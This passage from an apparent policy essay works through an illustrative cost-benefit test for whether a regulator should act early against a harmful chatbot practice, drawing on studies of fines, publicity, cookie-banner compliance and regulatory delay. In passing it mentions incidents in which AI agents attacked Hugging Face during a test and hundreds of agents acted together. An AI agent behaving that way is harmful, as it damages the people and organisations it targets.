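A regulator can compare the costs of the two choices. The test below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. The regulator should act now if

*qhT* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *pR* + *E*

where

- *h* is the harm the practice does each month;
- *T* is the number of months until regulators reach a shared position;
- *q* is the share of the harm that early action would stop;
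- *p* is the chance that a court or a later government overturns the action;
- *L* is the value of a clear precedent;
- *R* is the cost of a reversal, such as wasted legal fees and a product withdrawn for nothing;
- *E* is the expected cost of other firms following a wrong reading of the law.

The left side is what the regulator gains by acting now, and the right side is what it risks.

Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards does €2 million of harm a month, and an early order would halve it. The order has a 40% chance of failing. A clear precedent is worth €5 million, a reversal would cost €20 million, and firms following a wrong reading would lose €2 million.

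If a shared position is 12 months away, the order prevents 0.5 × 2 × 12 = €12 million of harm and the precedent adds 0.6 × 5 = €3 million, for a total benefit of €15 million. The risk of reversal costs 0.4 × 20 = €8 million and the wrong reading costs €2 million, for a total of €10 million. The benefits exceed the costs by €5 million, so the regulator should act.

If the shared position is six months away, the order prevents only €6 million of harm. The left side falls to €9 million, which is less than the €10 million on the right, so the regulator should wait. The two sides are equal if the shared position is seven months away.

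Whether to act early depends on the strength of the case as well as the length of the wait. If the wait is 12 months, the regulator should act unless the chance of failure is above 60%. If it is six months, the limit is 36%, so a slightly stronger case than the one in the example would be worth bringing.

### Permanent harm and cheaper first steps

The example assumes that each month's harm ends with the month. But some harm lasts, such as when personal data remains in a trained model. Suppose this lasting damage adds another €1 million for each month of delay, so that *h* is 3. With six months to go, the left side is €12 million and the regulator should act. The break-even point falls from seven months to less than five.

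The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* quotes draft American guidance suggesting that agencies could sometimes treat a regulation like a financial option, where waiting is valuable if new information is coming. The draft also warned that delay may be especially harmful when a regulation protects against irreversible damage.

Early action can do permanent damage too. If a mistaken order would bankrupt a small company, *R* might be €35 million instead of €20 million. The right side would then be €16 million, and the regulator should wait even with 12 months to go.

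An information request changes the calculation more. It directly stops perhaps a tenth of the harm and sets no real precedent, so *L* might be 1. But few companies get one overturned, and a reversal costs little. With *p* at 0.1, *R* at 2 and *E* at 0.5, the left side at six months is €2.1 million and the right side is €0.7 million. The request is worth sending even if a shared position is only weeks away.

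The regulator can also use the answers to decide whether to bring a full case. Suppose the request takes two months, leaving four before the shared position, and reveals such clear failures that the chance of losing falls from 40% to 20%. The left side is now 4 + 4 = €8 million and the right side is 4 + 2 = €6 million, so the regulator should act, although waiting was the better choice two months earlier. If the answers instead show that the company's safeguards are good, the regulator has avoided an expensive mistake.

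In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study another middle course. In their model, a company learns about a new technology both by expanding its use and by letting time pass. The regulator limits how fast the company may expand and adjusts the limit over time. They show that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, however the company learns, and is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator will not later want to abandon.

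A data protection authority might apply the idea by limiting how many users a chatbot company can add each month while the authority works out what the law requires. The harm would stay small, and the company would lose less than under a ban like Italy's. But such a limit would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it during a test, regardless of the number of users.

### Whether a fine changes firms that were not fined

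An early fine may also influence companies that the regulator never contacts. In the test, this raises *q*, the share of harm that early action stops. If *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the regulator should act even with six months to go.

The best measurements come from older industries. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) used monthly pollution reports from 1988 to 1996 to study 217 large American pulp and paper mills. It estimates that one additional fine cut the chance of a violation across the state by about 64% in the first year after the fine and 27% in the second. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. The size of the fine mattered much less, since raising it by 10% reduced violations by only about 1%.

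The mills all had permits stating how much they could discharge, so they knew what compliance meant. The result supports early fines for clear duties, such as publishing a summary of training data. A developer that sees a competitor fined for "inadequate" safeguards may be just as frightened but not know what to change.

Shimshack and Ward also found no detectable effect from formal orders and notices that carried no fine, which weakens the case for relying on gentle first steps alone. An information request can improve the regulator's next decision, but other companies may ignore it.

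Publicity can have a similar effect to a fine. The US workplace safety agency issues a press release when a penalty passes a threshold of $40,000 to $45,000, and Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that threshold to isolate the effect of publicity. He found that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 additional inspections. The American Economic Association's summary of his work, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports 73% fewer violations at other workplaces within about three miles. But companies improved only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the bad publicity to make demands. Chatbot users seldom have a comparable organisation, although business customers may.

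Ireland's data protection authority did not name the companies it stopped from training on private messages, and the AI Office did not name those that received its August letters. If Johnson's results carry over to AI, naming them would have been an easy way to influence other firms.

### What the French fines did

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest evidence on a European rule that began unclear. The researchers replayed archived 2018–2024 copies of 11,364 websites in 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a cookie banner throughout, the share offering a way to refuse cookies rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. Their tool detected only about half of the banners they found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

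In France, the number of sites with a refusal option jumped after the CNIL fined Google and Facebook on 31 December 2021. By March 2022, 16% more sites had one, and another 22% followed by September. Researchers saw no similar rise after the CNIL published its guidance or when the grace period ended. This suggests that many sites waited to add the option until they saw a company punished.

The evidence has limits. The French figures come from 81 websites, and refusal options also spread in other countries in 2022. One of the researchers works for the CNIL. The privacy group noyb was also pressing websites directly. In May 2021 it targeted 500 sites that used the same banner supplier, and by August 42% of them had fixed their problems.

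Comparing countries gives a different impression. Compliance was higher where regulators had brought more cookie cases, with a correlation of 0.42 (0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with published guidance was 0.62, but regulators that publish guidance are probably more active in other ways too. Denmark had the highest compliance, 61%, with no fines on record, and Slovakia reached 43% with neither cases nor guidance. The two findings are compatible if websites learn from guidance what to change and fines persuade them to do it.

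According to the CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), the share of popular sites that stored more than six advertising or other third-party cookies before a visitor accepted or refused them fell from 24% to 12% between January 2021 and August 2022. Over the whole campaign, the CNIL checked 125 sites, ordered 94 organisations to comply, and closed those cases once they had done so. It also imposed eight fines totalling €421 million. Orders without fines therefore brought the organisations that received them into compliance, though the threat of a fine probably helped.

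However, earlier fines did not resolve the CNIL's concerns about Google, which it fined another €325 million in September 2025, partly over cookies. Large companies can also delay payment for years. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* cites a report by RTE, the Irish broadcaster, that companies had paid only €20 million of more than €4 billion in Irish data protection fines.

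### Nobody knows how long agreement will take

The test depends most on *T*, which regulators are bad at predicting. The CNIL's grace period lasted 1.75 times as long as it had announced. If a planned six-month wait overruns by the same proportion, it will last ten and a half months. The left side then comes to €13.5 million, and the regulator should have acted at the start.

A regulator can also repeat the mistake indefinitely. If it believes each time it applies the test that agreement is six months away, it will keep waiting. It can avoid this by setting a date in advance on which it will act with or without a shared position.

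*T* also depends on what the regulator does. The European Data Protection Board created its ChatGPT taskforce within weeks of the Italian ban, so early action by one authority may have started talks among the others. But Potter, in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, found that American agencies pace their rules to protect their own interests, and that a rule's complexity did not explain the delay. An agency that blames a hard technical question may be waiting for a friendlier government.

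Croy raises a more general problem with Collingridge's advice. A regulator needs rough cost estimates to choose the option that is cheapest to correct, but nobody has them in a technology's early years. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. The same is true of *h* and *R* for a new AI system. Croy answers that people usually know something, and that when they know very little they should try several approaches. European authorities did this with ChatGPT, when Italy banned it and others investigated. The lead authority rule leaves less room for such variety once a company has settled in one country.

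### Waiting makes practices harder to change

The example assumes the same harm every month, but harm grows as a popular product gains users and other companies build on it. If the harm starts at €2 million a month and grows by 10% each month, an early order prevents €7.7 million over six months instead of €6 million. The left side rises to €10.7 million, just enough to justify acting.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) goes further and argues that the downsides of delay often multiply, while those of early action only add up. Its example is an AI system connected to critical infrastructure, where one failure can spread to other systems. The argument is plausible for the agent incidents, in which hundreds of agents worked together, but less so for cookie banners. The paper describes this pattern as common but does not measure how often it occurs.

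Companies also learn from a regulator's inaction. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) says that before 2018, when many European authorities could not impose serious fines, some online advertisers may have decided that breaking the law was worth the small risk. The paper warns that if authorities continue not to enforce the GDPR, companies in other sectors may conclude that they can ignore it too.

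A firm date has the opposite effect if people believe it. *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, by Fagan and Khan, models a situation in which lawmakers announce when a protective measure will start and citizens then decide how much to prepare. People prepare less when the date is later, so the best date is earlier than it would be if the date did not affect preparation. But lawmakers who act too early know less and may adopt a measure that nobody needed. Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing, which is often untrue of a regulator and the companies it supervises. Their reasoning still shows a drawback of postponement that the test leaves out. Companies that prepared for Colorado's first law, or for the EU's original high-risk deadline, have less reason to prepare early next time.

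### The regulator's own interests

A regulator with a small staff gives up other work when it brings a case. Suppose the people working on the chatbot case could have prevented €6 million of harm elsewhere. The right side then rises from €10 million to €16 million, so the regulator should not bring the case even with 12 months to go. This trade-off matters for the AI Office, where about 36 people evaluate models.

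A limited budget also affects the choice of targets. *Costly Sanctions and the Treatment of Frequent Violators in Regulatory Settings*, a later study of water pollution by Shimshack and Ward, found that an extra sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at firms that seldom broke the rules. These firms rarely need punishing, so it costs little to keep up the threat. Regulators usually concentrate on frequent violators instead. In a new field they may not yet know which firms seldom break the rules, and this is another reason to begin with information requests.

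Officials also think about their own power and reputation. Brummer and his co-authors note in *Regulation by Enforcement* that an agency may use a lawsuit to extend its authority where making a rule would be politically costly. Officials receive any praise when the agency announces the case, and they may have left if a court overturns it years later. Caution can be just as self-interested, because a regulator that loses in court is publicly embarrassed, while the people harmed by a delay are often unaware of it.

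A regulator that will deal with the same industry for years also wants companies to see it as fair. According to MLex, CNIL official du Marais defended an interim period before enforcement partly because it would mean "the industry isn't caught by surprise".

The test also adds up costs that fall on different people, as if €1 million lost by users and €1 million lost by a developer were interchangeable. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, point out that the timing of a law determines who gains and who loses, as well as when. They argue that legal limits on timing can stop officials from serving their own interests at the public's expense. The AI Act's timetable for general-purpose models was such a limit, because the AI Office could not postpone its own powers. Such limits do not bind legislators, who postponed the high-risk duties.
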